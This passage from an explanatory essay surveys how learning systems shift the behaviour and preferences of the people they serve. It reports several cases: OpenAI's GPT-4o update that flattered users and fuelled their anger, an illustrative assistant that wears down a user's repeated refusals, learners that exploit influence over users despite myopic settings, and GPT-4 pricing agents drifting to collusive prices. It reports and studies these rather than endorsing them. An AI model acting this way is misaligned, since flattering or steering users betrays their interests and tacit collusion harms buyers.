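where ℓ is the penalty for error. A model is performatively *stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it gives rise to, so that retraining just returns the same model. It is performatively *optimal* if its performative risk is the lowest possible.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that these can differ. Their formula also fits a house that forecasts whether its resident will be home by six. Suppose that, without the forecast's influence, he is home by then on 70 per cent of weekdays and 30 per cent of weekend days. He likes coming back to a warm room, so the forecast affects him a little. For every ten points the forecast is above or below 50 per cent, his actual chance of being home by six moves two points in the same direction.

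If the house forecasts a 70 per cent chance that he will be home on a weekday, he will be home on 74 per cent of weekdays. After retraining, it forecasts 74 per cent and he is home on 74.8 per cent, and with further retraining both figures soon reach 75. That model is stable, and its average squared error is 0.1875. Yet a model that forecast 83 per cent would have a lower error, 0.1833, even though he would be home on only 77 per cent of weekdays. The exaggerated forecast scores better because it makes his behaviour more regular and therefore easier to predict.

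Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways of reducing error *learning* and *steering*. On the data that the stable model produced, the exaggerated forecast has an error of 0.1944, which is worse than the stable model's. Its advantage therefore comes entirely from steering the man's behaviour, not from learning more about him.

Perdomo and colleagues also proved when repeated retraining settles down. It does so if

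ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, β measures how much the slope of the penalty changes when the data change, and γ measures how sharply the penalty curves upwards around its lowest point. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the resident example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each time.

If people respond too abruptly to a model's forecasts, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below a half and 0 otherwise, so retraining flips the forecast between 1 and 0 indefinitely. Something similar can happen when a navigation service reports a quiet road and drivers fill it. If the penalty used in training does not curve upwards enough, even a very weak response can keep the model swinging between extremes.

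A model that settles can still be a bad one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that arrive there never contradict the model. The basic theory also assumes that people have no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. The invented thermostat breaks this assumption, because its users would object to a setting of 18° in the first week but say nothing about it in the sixth. Later work covers such gradual responses, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports similar stability results for retraining language models. But to apply the condition, a manufacturer would need to know how strongly households respond, which it can observe only after putting the model into their homes.

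### When changing people raises the score

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated whether a learning program would find the exaggerated forecast, which has a lower error. They use *auto-induced distributional shift* to mean a change in a system's incoming data that the system's own behaviour causes. They worry about systems that improve their scores this way when nobody wants them to, but they do not regard the shift as bad in itself. A good collision alarm, for example, prevents the crashes it predicts.

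Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is *present* if changing people would raise the system's score. It is *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and experience would come to act on it, and *pursued* if the learner does act on it. Designers often rely on an incentive staying hidden, for example by training a program to care only about its immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues built two very simple tests of whether this works.

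In the first example, a program has to guess two random numbers that both average zero, so its best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easy to predict. A program that does this accepts a larger error now in return for an easier task later.

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the program plays against its own previous move. Defecting gains it half a point in this round but loses it a full point in the next. The researchers set it to count only the present round, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to use its influence over future rounds despite that setting.

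Ordinary training methods almost always passed. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest fifth. They did not change the reward, but large populations often failed both tests. The copying step favoured learners that were doing well because of circumstances they had created earlier.

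Q-learning, the method Mozer used for the lights in his house, failed the second test in three of five runs, even without a population. Its discount factor was zero, as his was. A program that mostly repeats its last move tends to cooperate when it has cooperated before, so it credits its current cooperation with the good circumstances that its earlier cooperation produced. As far as anyone knows, Mozer's lighting system offered no such delayed reward. Still, setting the discount factor to zero does not guarantee that a program will ignore the long-term effects of its choices.

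Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers who got articles they did not care for used the service less. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, both the readership and its interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall. In most runs, only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. Population-based training caused more shift than ordinary training only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, and caused less shift below that level. Because the researchers had built the shift into their simulation, the result shows only that a change of training method can increase it.

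The researchers also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it could not benefit from changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the failures in the two simple tests but did not work well for the recommender. The equivalent for thermostats would be to move each program to a new house every week, which would lose most of what it had learned about the people in any one house.

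### Recommenders that assume fixed tastes

A system can influence people without having any incentive to do so. Many recommenders estimate each person's tastes as if they were fixed. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, worked out what happens when tastes instead drift towards whatever the system recommends.

In their model, a list of numbers describes a user's tastes, and similar lists describe the items. After each recommendation, the user's numbers move slightly towards the item's, by smaller amounts as time goes on. The recommender uses the user's ratings to update its estimate of those tastes. A parameter, a, controls how strongly it leans towards the items it currently ranks highest for that user. When a is zero, it recommends items at random, and when a is high, it keeps recommending the top-ranked item.

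For a single user, the estimate and the tastes end up equal, so the recommender looks entirely successful. If *a* is low enough, they meet at the same point whatever the user liked at first. If *a* is high, there are several possible end points, each close to some item, and the user's early preferences determine which one they reach. In an example with three items, raising *a* from 7 to 8 changed the number of end points from one to several. With many users, this produces *filter bubbles*, groups of people who each come to prefer the kind of thing the system keeps showing them.

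Users can also affect one another through the recommender. In one simulation, a user who accounted for only 2 per cent of visits ended up with the tastes of a frequent user she superficially resembled, because the system had too little data to tell them apart. When she visited as often as the other user, the system gave them different recommendations and their tastes diverged.

Lankireddy and colleagues conclude that recommenders can learn people's tastes in most cases, partly because those tastes become simpler. This assumes that people's tastes move towards what they are shown, but many people tire of things they see often. If the assumption holds even roughly, though, a recommender's accuracy is a poor test of whether it has left its users' tastes unchanged.

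### Intended, rewarded or accidental

The hypothetical thermostat's step of half a degree a week could have come about in several ways. The manufacturer may have chosen it after reading that people get used to cooler rooms, in which case the company intended to influence them. Or it may have let software try many step sizes over several winters and keep whichever saved the most gas with the fewest complaints. Nobody at the company would have needed to think about habits, but the software would still have selected for changing them, because people complain less about a step they get used to. Or an engineer may have picked half a degree because it was a round number, and the occupant's adaptation was a side effect.

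The room is equally cold in each case, but the remedy differs. A regulator can tell a company to abandon a plan, and engineers can alter a score once they see what it rewards. A side effect will continue until somebody looks for it. Krueger and colleagues add that removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences does not give it an incentive to preserve them.

The evidence so far has come from equations and simulations. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, acknowledged that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence real recommenders have on preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite some evidence of influence in general, from an experiment in which Facebook altered what 689,003 people saw in their feeds. The emotional tone of their posts shifted, but the effect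 on each person was tiny. Two company decisions show more clearly how a proxy can go wrong outside the laboratory.

### Facebook's meaningful interactions

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would change its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions", mainly among friends and family, in place of passive scrolling through videos and news. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on the site. His engineers could not measure how meaningful an interaction was, so the new ranking favoured posts that the software predicted people would react to, comment on or share. Using internal company documents, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that a like counted for one point, a reaction such as an angry face for five, and a substantial comment for thirty.

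An angry comment could earn thirty points, just as a kind one could. According to the same documents, political parties in Europe told Facebook that the change had pushed them towards more negative messages. One Polish party's team said that the negative share of its posts rose from about half to 80 per cent after the change. Facebook's own researchers warned that the ranking was having unhealthy side effects on political and news content. The feedback loop here depended on people changing what they wrote. The ranking rewarded anger, so parties posted more angry messages, and the comments on those messages raised their ranking again.

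The effect on readers is much less certain. Facebook replied that political divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. In a 2023 study in *Science*, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched consenting users to a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent less time on Facebook and saw different material, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. By contrast, Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study from 2018 in which people who gave up Facebook became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither experiment isolated the 2018 ranking change or could undo its effect on what politicians had learned to write.

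### An update that was too agreeable

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model behind ChatGPT, to make its personality more intuitive and to take better account of users' feedback. OpenAI explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

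The updated model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and most users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they read it, but they may not be glad of it a month later. The case documents only the half of the loop in which users' approval made the model more agreeable, because three days are too few to show that the flattery changed anyone's tastes.

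In *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, Yao (2026) suggests how a system might change the person it learns from. In an illustrative scene, an exhausted employee tells an assistant several times that he does not want to write a report that night. The assistant treats each refusal as a request for an easier way to write it. Eventually he gives in, finishes the report and trusts the assistant more. The assistant's earlier guesses about him remain in the conversation and influence its later ones, and his giving in appears to confirm them. Yao offers no data on how often this happens.

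### Telling acceptable influence from unacceptable

It would not be sensible to forbid all influence, because some of it is welcome. A music service that introduces someone to jazz changes her tastes, and she may be delighted. Researchers have therefore looked for a way to distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones.

Carroll and colleagues propose defining some *safe shifts* in people's tastes in advance and penalising a recommender for moving people far from them. One crude version treats a person's initial tastes as safe. Another uses the "natural" shifts that would have occurred without interference. Ideally, these would be the changes in a person who knew everything on offer and could choose freely from it. Since no such person exists, the researchers used the changes that would follow from random recommendations.

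The idea was tested on simulated users whose preferences drifted towards tastes they expected to be able to satisfy. The table shows how well the chosen items suited the users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have had under random recommendations.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
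| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scored best when judged by the users' current tastes, because it had shifted those tastes towards what it could satisfy. By their earlier tastes, its choices would have had no value. The penalty largely prevented this shift, though it reduced engagement somewhat. But the researchers trained the penalised system on the same three measures they then used to judge it, and they chose a setting in which manipulation would be rewarded. More encouragingly, the penalty also worked when the system learned from a model of the users built only from records of what they had seen and chosen.

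Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that random recommendations are a strange standard of what is natural. The difficulty is worse in the model analysed by Lankireddy and colleagues, where purely random recommendations draw everyone to the average of the catalogue and erase their initial differences. A system that stayed close to that baseline would help make everyone alike.

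Ashton and Franklin propose asking people about their *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. Someone may enjoy a film but wish they did not. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so he would benefit from a recommender that changed his taste. Ashton and Franklin also want systems to explain how a recommendation might change someone and get that person's consent first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

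This works well for the jazz listener but is less practical for a heating system that makes small changes all winter. People also may not know how they want to change. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could influence the meta-preferences themselves, and so obtain consent that it had helped to create. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, which would make this harder but not impossible.

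Kanwal and Tran propose *bounded influence*, a limit on how far a system may move someone's preferences from where they would have been under some baseline policy. If Δ(t) is that distance at time t, they require that

Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step, and the sum of all Δ(t) ≤ B

They describe the first limit as a cap on the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline, which works better. In the thermostat example, the temperature the occupant is used to never moves by more than half a degree in a week, so a speed limit of half a degree a week would never stop the drift. A limit of 1° from his original 21° would stop it in the third week.

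That calculation assumes that he would otherwise have stayed used to 21°, but he might have turned the heating down anyway when the gas bill came. Any baseline a designer picks describes how the person would have behaved in circumstances that did not occur. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, suggesting minimal intervention in some settings and comparison with a human tutor in education. They also acknowledge that nobody can observe preferences directly.

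One way to avoid this would be to require a system to do at least as well as inaction, judged by every set of preferences the person might develop. Kanwal and Tran report that Carroll and others examined such a rule in later work. Doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so a system that followed it would often do nothing.

Experiments offer a partial answer. A manufacturer could leave the thermostats in some randomly chosen homes unchanged and compare them with the rest, which would show how much the device influenced households on average. This seems well worth doing, and it would have revealed the hypothetical thermostat's effect within a few weeks. But it would not show what any particular person would have wanted without the device. The manufacturer could not find that out by putting the heating back to 21° after six weeks to see whether the occupant preferred it, because by then he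 would be used to about 18.5°. He would probably find the room stuffy and turn the heating down, and the program would record that he likes a cool house.

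## What happens when many adaptive systems share one environment

A learning thermostat and the family using it adapt to each other. If a second adaptive system affects the same people, each system also learns from the other's effects. This is Hildebrandt's multi-agent level, where blinds, lights and a power-saving program left a resident in half-darkness although all three worked as designed. Each program improves its own score, which usually leaves out its effect on the others' scores. Together, the programs can therefore produce a result that no designer wanted or would find by testing only their own product.

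Economists have studied this most closely in pricing, where they can record what every seller does and compare it with what competition should produce.

### Two sellers and a table of estimates

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two pricing programs into a simulated market and told them nothing about it. Both used Q-learning, the method behind Mozer's lights, but with profit to maximise in place of cost to minimise. They sold similar products that cost 1 to make. Demand for the first seller's product was

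q₁ = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices and the final 1 represents buying neither product. A seller who cuts its price takes customers from its rival and also attracts some people who would have bought nothing.

If each seller charges whatever earns it most given the other's price, both end up at about 1.47, the competitive price. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.92. With sales multiplied by 100 for readability, each seller earns 22 per round at the competitive price and 34 at the monopoly price. The temptation to undercut normally keeps prices down. A seller who drops to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.92 earns about 41 in that round and leaves its rival with 20.

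In each round, the programs chose among 15 prices and stored only the two prices from the previous round. That made 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 estimates for each seller. The discount factor was 0.95, so profit in the next round counted almost as much as profit now. The programs picked prices at random at first, then gradually relied more on their estimates.

In the main experiment of 1,000 runs, the sellers gained on average 85 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would have brought. The figure stayed between 70 and 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation. The programs were not instructed to collude and could communicate only through their prices.

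### What happens after a price cut

To find out why neither seller undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues took pricing programs whose behaviour had settled, made one cut its price for a single round, and then let both follow the strategies they had learned. When the settled price was 1.78, the rival lowered its price to about 1.54 in the next round, whether the cut had been large or small. In most cases both prices were back at their original level after five to seven rounds. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically reducing the cutter's long-run profit by 3 or 4 per cent.

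The programs learned to retaliate without anyone writing a rule for it. Each program's table has a row for when one seller has just charged 1.78 and the other 1.66. During the random phase, each program tried every price in that row about 20 times, and a low price came out best. Both programs were filling in their tables from the same rounds, so each table adapted to the other.

Economists reserve *collusion* for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding each other for keeping prices high and punishing cuts. Two checks suggested that the programs had learned to collude. When the researchers lowered the discount factor to 0.35, so that later losses hardly counted, the extra profit fell to 16 per cent. Programs without memory, which could not respond to a price cut, also priced almost competitively. Adding sellers weakened the effect but did not remove it. With three sellers, 64 per cent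 of the extra profit remained, and with four, 56 per cent remained.

With middling settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds of training on average, which is about eight years for a shop that changes its prices every five minutes. Prices began to rise much earlier than that, and a firm could train its program in a simulation first. But when Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners, the extra profit fell to about 20 per cent. Most of the extra profit returned after less than a tenth of the original training time, which could still take a real shop most of a year.

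### Punishment or habit?

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that pricing programs could settle on high prices even when they counted only the current round's profit, so the threat of later punishment cannot explain the result. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023) that the result came from how those programs explored. The programs started with profit estimates that were far too high, so each price they tried earned less than estimated and they switched to another. Such a program can settle on a price before it learns that undercutting is more profitable. When sellers without memory experimented at random instead, their prices ended at about 1.07, in a market where the product cost 1 and a monopolist would have charged 2.

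The reply deals well with those results. It also means that a technical choice about exploration can determine what customers pay, though few managers would think of it as a pricing decision.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) later made a more fundamental criticism in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market and reproduced both the high prices and the response to a price cut. They then stopped the learning and forced one seller to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs, the rival still dropped its price. In 914 pairs, the two sellers' tables led back to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 situations, so prices would have returned there after any disturbance.

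They also calculated the best possible plan for each seller against its partner's fixed table. Cutting the price once and then returning to normal usually lost money, as before, but the best plan earned 17.5 per cent more than the sellers were making. On this account, prices stayed high because the programs had stopped experimenting and never tried that plan.

Calvano and colleagues had already answered part of this in 2023, when they pointed out that textbook punishment strategies also react to a price rise, although they found it puzzling that systems would learn this by trial and error. In 2020 they had argued that a system merely returning to rest would not respond to a small price cut by first pushing prices even lower, as theirs did. That argument seems weak, because prices can easily dip further on the way back to rest. The 17.5 per cent figure is harder to answer, though it fell to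 10.4 per cent in five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained until they met the original test for stability.

The results also depend on how many prices a seller can choose from. With training fixed at two million rounds, increasing the number of prices from 15 to 200 lowered the average price from 64 to 23 per cent of the way to the monopoly price. Calvano and colleagues had still found 70 per cent of the extra profit with 100 prices, perhaps because they ran the programs until their behaviour settled.

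Customers pay about 1.78 under either explanation, so the dispute matters less to them than to a court deciding whether two sellers have anything resembling an agreement.

### Sellers that need no training

Language models avoid the eight-year problem. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of sellers run by GPT-4 in the same kind of market. Each model received the recent prices and its own sales, wrote plans for its next turn and set a price. The instructions told it to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperating or avoiding price wars. Within 300 rounds, the sellers were charging well above the competitive price.

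Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects on prices. Prices averaged 1.69 when the instructions added that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. When the instructions instead repeated that profit was important, prices were higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly level. The researchers tested GPT-5.2 with this second wording in February 2026, and its prices averaged 1.79.

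To test whether the written plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound their runs and replaced a model's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the model's next price by 0.039 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Retaliation was mild. With the wording that produced the highest prices, a ten-cent cut by a rival led to a cut of about one cent in the next round.

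A shopkeeper could start all this in good faith. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it replied that it would not.

Real competitors are rarely as similar as two copies of one model. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
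|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more data on rivals' prices than the other | 7% |
| One language model, one Q-learning program still learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one. The figure for three sellers is surprising and suggests that adding a competitor does not always help.

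Coordination between programs does not always hurt buyers. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers' programs set prices and bid for advertising space. They learned to bid less, which cut the sellers' costs and could bring prices down.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, when the country already required stations to report their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used those records to look for an effect outside the laboratory. They had no list of which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. According to a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, the team counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four measures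 changed within four weeks. The measures included how often the station changed its prices and how fast it reacted to its rivals. About a fifth of stations met this test.

A station that buys software may differ from its neighbours in other ways that affect its profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers used how widely each station's brand had adopted the software, which is less likely to reflect conditions on one street. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent, but stations without a local competitor saw no such gain. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent. An earlier version by Assad had estimated the two effects at 9 and 28 per cent, so the pattern is more certain than the exact numbers.

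After adoption, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This pattern looks more like deliberate price-matching than the laboratory programs' behavior did, because those programs also cut their prices after a rise.

Nobody outside the industry knows whether learning caused this. Vendors advertise software that learns, but the researchers could not observe which program any station used. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations used software from one company, a2i Systems, so a shared supplier may explain part of the effect. Fixed rules could also explain it, since Brown and MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) shows in a model that simple programs reacting to rivals' prices can raise prices without collusion. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey in which only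 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software called their algorithms self-learning.

### A law that looks for an agreement

Competition law in most countries prohibits agreements between competitors, but not high prices as such. Two shopkeepers who watch each other's prices and both decide against a price war have usually done nothing illegal. According to Clark and Ershov, authorities look for communication because high prices can have innocent causes and because the rules people use to set prices are hidden in their heads.

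Software weakens the second reason because an authority can seize a program and test it in a simulated market, as Calvano and colleagues proposed in 2020. The later criticism shows that such a test could easily mislead, since a program that drops its price after a rival's cut may also drop it after any other event.

The law is easier to apply when competitors share one supplier, which can carry information between them. Most recent American cases are of this kind. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) lists allegations about housing, hotels, health insurance, potatoes, pork and poultry. The main target in housing was RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. When asked about a 14.5 per cent rise in Nashville's rents, one of its executives said of the software, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly."

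In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to recommend rents. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim by Las Vegas hotel guests, holding that hotels do not restrain trade merely by each licensing the same pricing software. By then the guests had dropped their argument that the hotels had conspired with one another.

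That October, New York barred landlords from setting rents with software that pools data from several owners. The same month, California made it illegal to use a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or to coerce anyone into adopting its prices. It also made such cases easier to bring. Both laws target software that several sellers share, and neither clearly covers the situation in the 2020 experiment, where each seller has its own program and nobody has agreed to anything.

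Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who told a conference in May 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad was telling companies to understand their software, but his statement does not make an independently set price illegal.

### Thermostats that start at six

Heating systems can produce a joint result without reacting to one another. Suppose 1,000 homes each need to run a five-kilowatt heat pump for an hour in the morning. If the running times are spread evenly between five and eight o'clock, about a third of the pumps run at any moment and together draw about 1.7 megawatts. If they all start at six, they draw five megawatts. Each home uses the same energy and is equally warm in both cases, but the grid needs three times the capacity in the second.

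Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University found signs of thermostats drawing power at the same time in records that Ecobee owners had donated for research. This happened because the thermostats came set to switch on before dawn, according to Nanowerk's *Smart thermostats inadvertently strain electric power grids* (2022). World Energy reports that if hundreds of them start at six, demand on the grid peaks at 6:05. In a New York winter, that is about an hour before daylight, so solar panels are producing nothing. Lee and Zhang estimate that these schedules raise peak demand by nearly 50 per cent, according to IoT M2M Council's *Smart thermostats strain electricity grids*.

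That figure is best read as a forecast for when most homes heat with electricity. Zhang told Utility Dive that he was not saying the problem existed yet, because few homes had heat pumps.

Automation, rather than learning, produced this peak. Thermostats that learned when each household gets up might spread the load a little, but probably not much, since most people get up at similar times. Staggering the start times, one of Zhang's suggestions, would spread it more. A single thermostat could not detect this benefit from its own records, because one home's temperature and bill don't show what the neighbours' heating is doing.

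### Shortcuts through a village

Route-guidance apps have the same difficulty. Suppose a main road always takes 20 minutes, while a shortcut through a village takes 10 minutes when empty, plus one minute for every 20 cars an hour that use it. An app that gives each driver the fastest route will send cars through the village until the shortcut also takes 20 minutes, which happens at 200 cars an hour. At that point no driver saves any time, and the village has 200 more cars an hour. If only 100 cars an hour took the shortcut, each would save five minutes, but the app would have to send all the other drivers along the slower main road.

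The app needs only current travel times to do this, so again it does not have to learn. Each driver gets correct advice, but the calculation does not include the villagers.

It is hard to find good measurements of how much traffic has moved onto local streets because of navigation apps. In the best-known case, Leonia, New Jersey, closed about 60 streets to non-residents at rush hour in January 2018 because apps were sending drivers through the town on their way to the George Washington Bridge. The closures show how strongly the town felt about the traffic, but not how many of those drivers would have found the side streets without the apps.

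### What the designer of one part could foresee

The thermostat maker chose the default start time and knew roughly how many devices it had sold. The morning peak from its own devices was a specified outcome, because anyone at the company could have predicted it from those two facts. The company could not have known how many homes would later install heat pumps, or what start time its competitors would choose. Similarly, a navigation company can count the cars it sends through a village, but not the cars a rival app sends.

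Pricing is less predictable. A programmer who wrote one of the sellers in the 2020 experiment could not have predicted that the price would settle at 1.78, because it depended on hundreds of thousands of random choices and on another program that was learning at the same time. Studying the finished program alone would not have helped either. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired trained sellers with others they had not trained with and allowed no further learning, four fifths of the price increase disappeared.

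Since 2020, anyone building a pricing program that learns has had published evidence that two such programs may push prices up together. A shop that develops its own program can test it against copies of itself, but not against the program its competitor runs. A vendor that supplies every petrol station in a small town could test the stations' programs against each other before selling them.

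## What happens to choice when options are adjusted in advance

If the pricing programs at both petrol stations in a small town have settled on a high price, a driver can still choose between the stations, but she can no longer choose cheap petrol. The two programs set her options before she arrived. A smart home can also set its occupants' options for heat, light, food and entertainment, in four ways.

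A smart environment can set a default, the option that takes effect if nobody does anything. Suppose a dishwasher learns that a family usually runs it overnight and starts preselecting 2 a.m. Anyone who needs clean plates for supper can press a different button.

A smart environment that adjusts options in advance can remove one before anyone notices it. A television might drop the local news from the twelve programmes on its opening screen because nobody has watched it for a month. A visiting grandmother might then assume that the television doesn't receive it.

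A smart environment can decide for a person, as a fridge does when it reorders milk. It can also change what the person wants, as a hypothetical thermostat might by cooling a room so slowly that the occupant gets used to the cold.

These overlap in practice. The local news may still be four screens down, and a default that hardly anyone changes is close to a decision. But they differ in how much choice they leave the person. The family can see the default and reject it. The grandmother could reject the television's selection only if she knew it was a selection, and the man in the cold room no longer wants to object.

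### A nudge that follows the driver

The economist Richard Thaler and the lawyer Cass Sunstein made defaults famous in 2008 with their book *Nudge*. The book is about *choice architecture*, the arrangement of options, defaults and information within which a person decides. A *nudge* is any feature of that arrangement that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit in front of the chocolate cake is nudging customers, who can still choose the cake.

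The legal scholar Karen Yeung argues in *'Hypernudge'* (2016) that software has turned this mild technique into a strong one. She compares a speed hump with the directions on Google Maps. Drivers can ignore either if they accept the jolt or the detour. But the hump is the same for everybody, so it also slows ambulances. Google Maps tracks each car and the traffic around it, and when a driver misses a turning, it works out new directions from her current position.

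Yeung explains the difference by breaking control into three parts: gathering information, setting a standard, and changing behaviour to meet it. A council that builds a speed hump does these one after another, over months. Yeung uses the term *hypernudge* for steering people through a choice architecture that software personalises and continuously updates from data. A hypernudge does all three parts at once. It responds to what the individual does and to trends among all the other users, and it sends data back to the company, which may find further uses for them. It can also affect far more people, since Facebook can change what millions of people see, while a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time.

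She calls such techniques extremely powerful, but supports this with examples rather than measurements. The average Facebook user could see about 1,500 posts a day but looks at 300, and few people who search the web go past the first page or two of results. These examples show how much the software selects, but not how far the selection changes what people go on to do.

Yeung objects to many nudges on moral grounds because they bypass a person's reasoning. She does not think that clicking "I accept" resolves the problem. By one estimate she cites, reading every privacy policy a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year, and someone who agrees to share data has not thereby agreed to be deceived. She imagines a cafeteria with a sign at the door explaining that the healthy food is at the front to make customers more likely to take it. The sign would make the nudge honest, but Yeung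 expects that it would also make the nudge less effective.

The economist Stuart Mills is less sure about that, because several experiments have found that nudges still work when people know about them. In *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, Mills (2022) also points out that personalising a nudge takes very little technology. In one American programme, school students received text messages about their applications for college funding, and a short script chose each message according to how much of the form the student had completed. Because such a simple system would not normally be called a hypernudge, Mills proposes a narrower definition, in which hypernudges are "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback".

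Under this definition, the dishwasher's preselected start is only a nudge. It becomes part of a hypernudge if the family presses "start now" and the machine responds by displaying a suggestion to start at ten o'clock, then the saving, and then a different message the next evening.

The narrower definition is better because it identifies what is new. Unlike a speed hump, a hypernudge keeps acting on a person after she has ignored it, and sometimes she can escape it only by giving up the service. Suppose a house makes forty suggestions a day and each takes three seconds to refuse. Refusing them all would take two minutes a day, or about twelve hours a year. Thaler and Sunstein say that a nudge must be "easy and cheap to avoid". Each of the forty suggestions passes that test, but the system as a whole arguably fails it, and so may not count as a nudge even though it consists entirely of nudges.

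Mills describes two further burdens. One is understanding the system. Suppose a service lets its users set the weights A, B and C in a formula that ranks posts:

Score = Ax + By + Cz

Here x might be the number of likes, y how recent the post is, and z its similarity to posts the user has read before. A user who sets C to 50 per cent still has to know how the software measures similarity. A real system may have a hundred such terms and let her adjust five. The other burden is being experimented on, because the system has to try different arrangements on people to determine which one works.

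### When nobody picks the arrangement

Yeung usually writes about a choice architect who prefers some outcome. Mills and Henrik Skaug Sætra have examined cases where software does the architect's job. They reduce that job to selecting, from a set of possible arrangements, the one likely to serve an objective best. A program can also do this, and they call such a program an *autonomous choice architect*.

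A restaurant menu shows how options can be adjusted in advance. At first the manager designs a printed menu that steers customers towards certain dishes. Then the restaurant puts the menu on a screen that switches from a daytime to an evening version at five o'clock. Finally, it gives each customer a personal menu in an app, arranged by a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to maximise long-term profit. At that stage nobody in the company chose the menu a particular customer sees, and nobody can explain it.

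The same thing can happen with the dishwasher. In this invented example, the manufacturer sets its software to maximise the share of washes run at night and supplies three control panel layouts.

| Layout | Washes run at night |
|---|---|
| Neither time preselected | 35% |
| 2 a.m. preselected | 70% |
| 2 a.m. preselected, "start now" on a second screen | 80% |

The software tries all three layouts and keeps the last. No employee decided to hide the button from this family. The same layout is still a default for the father, who knows the machine and can change it with two taps, but it removes an option for the visiting grandmother, who never finds the second screen.

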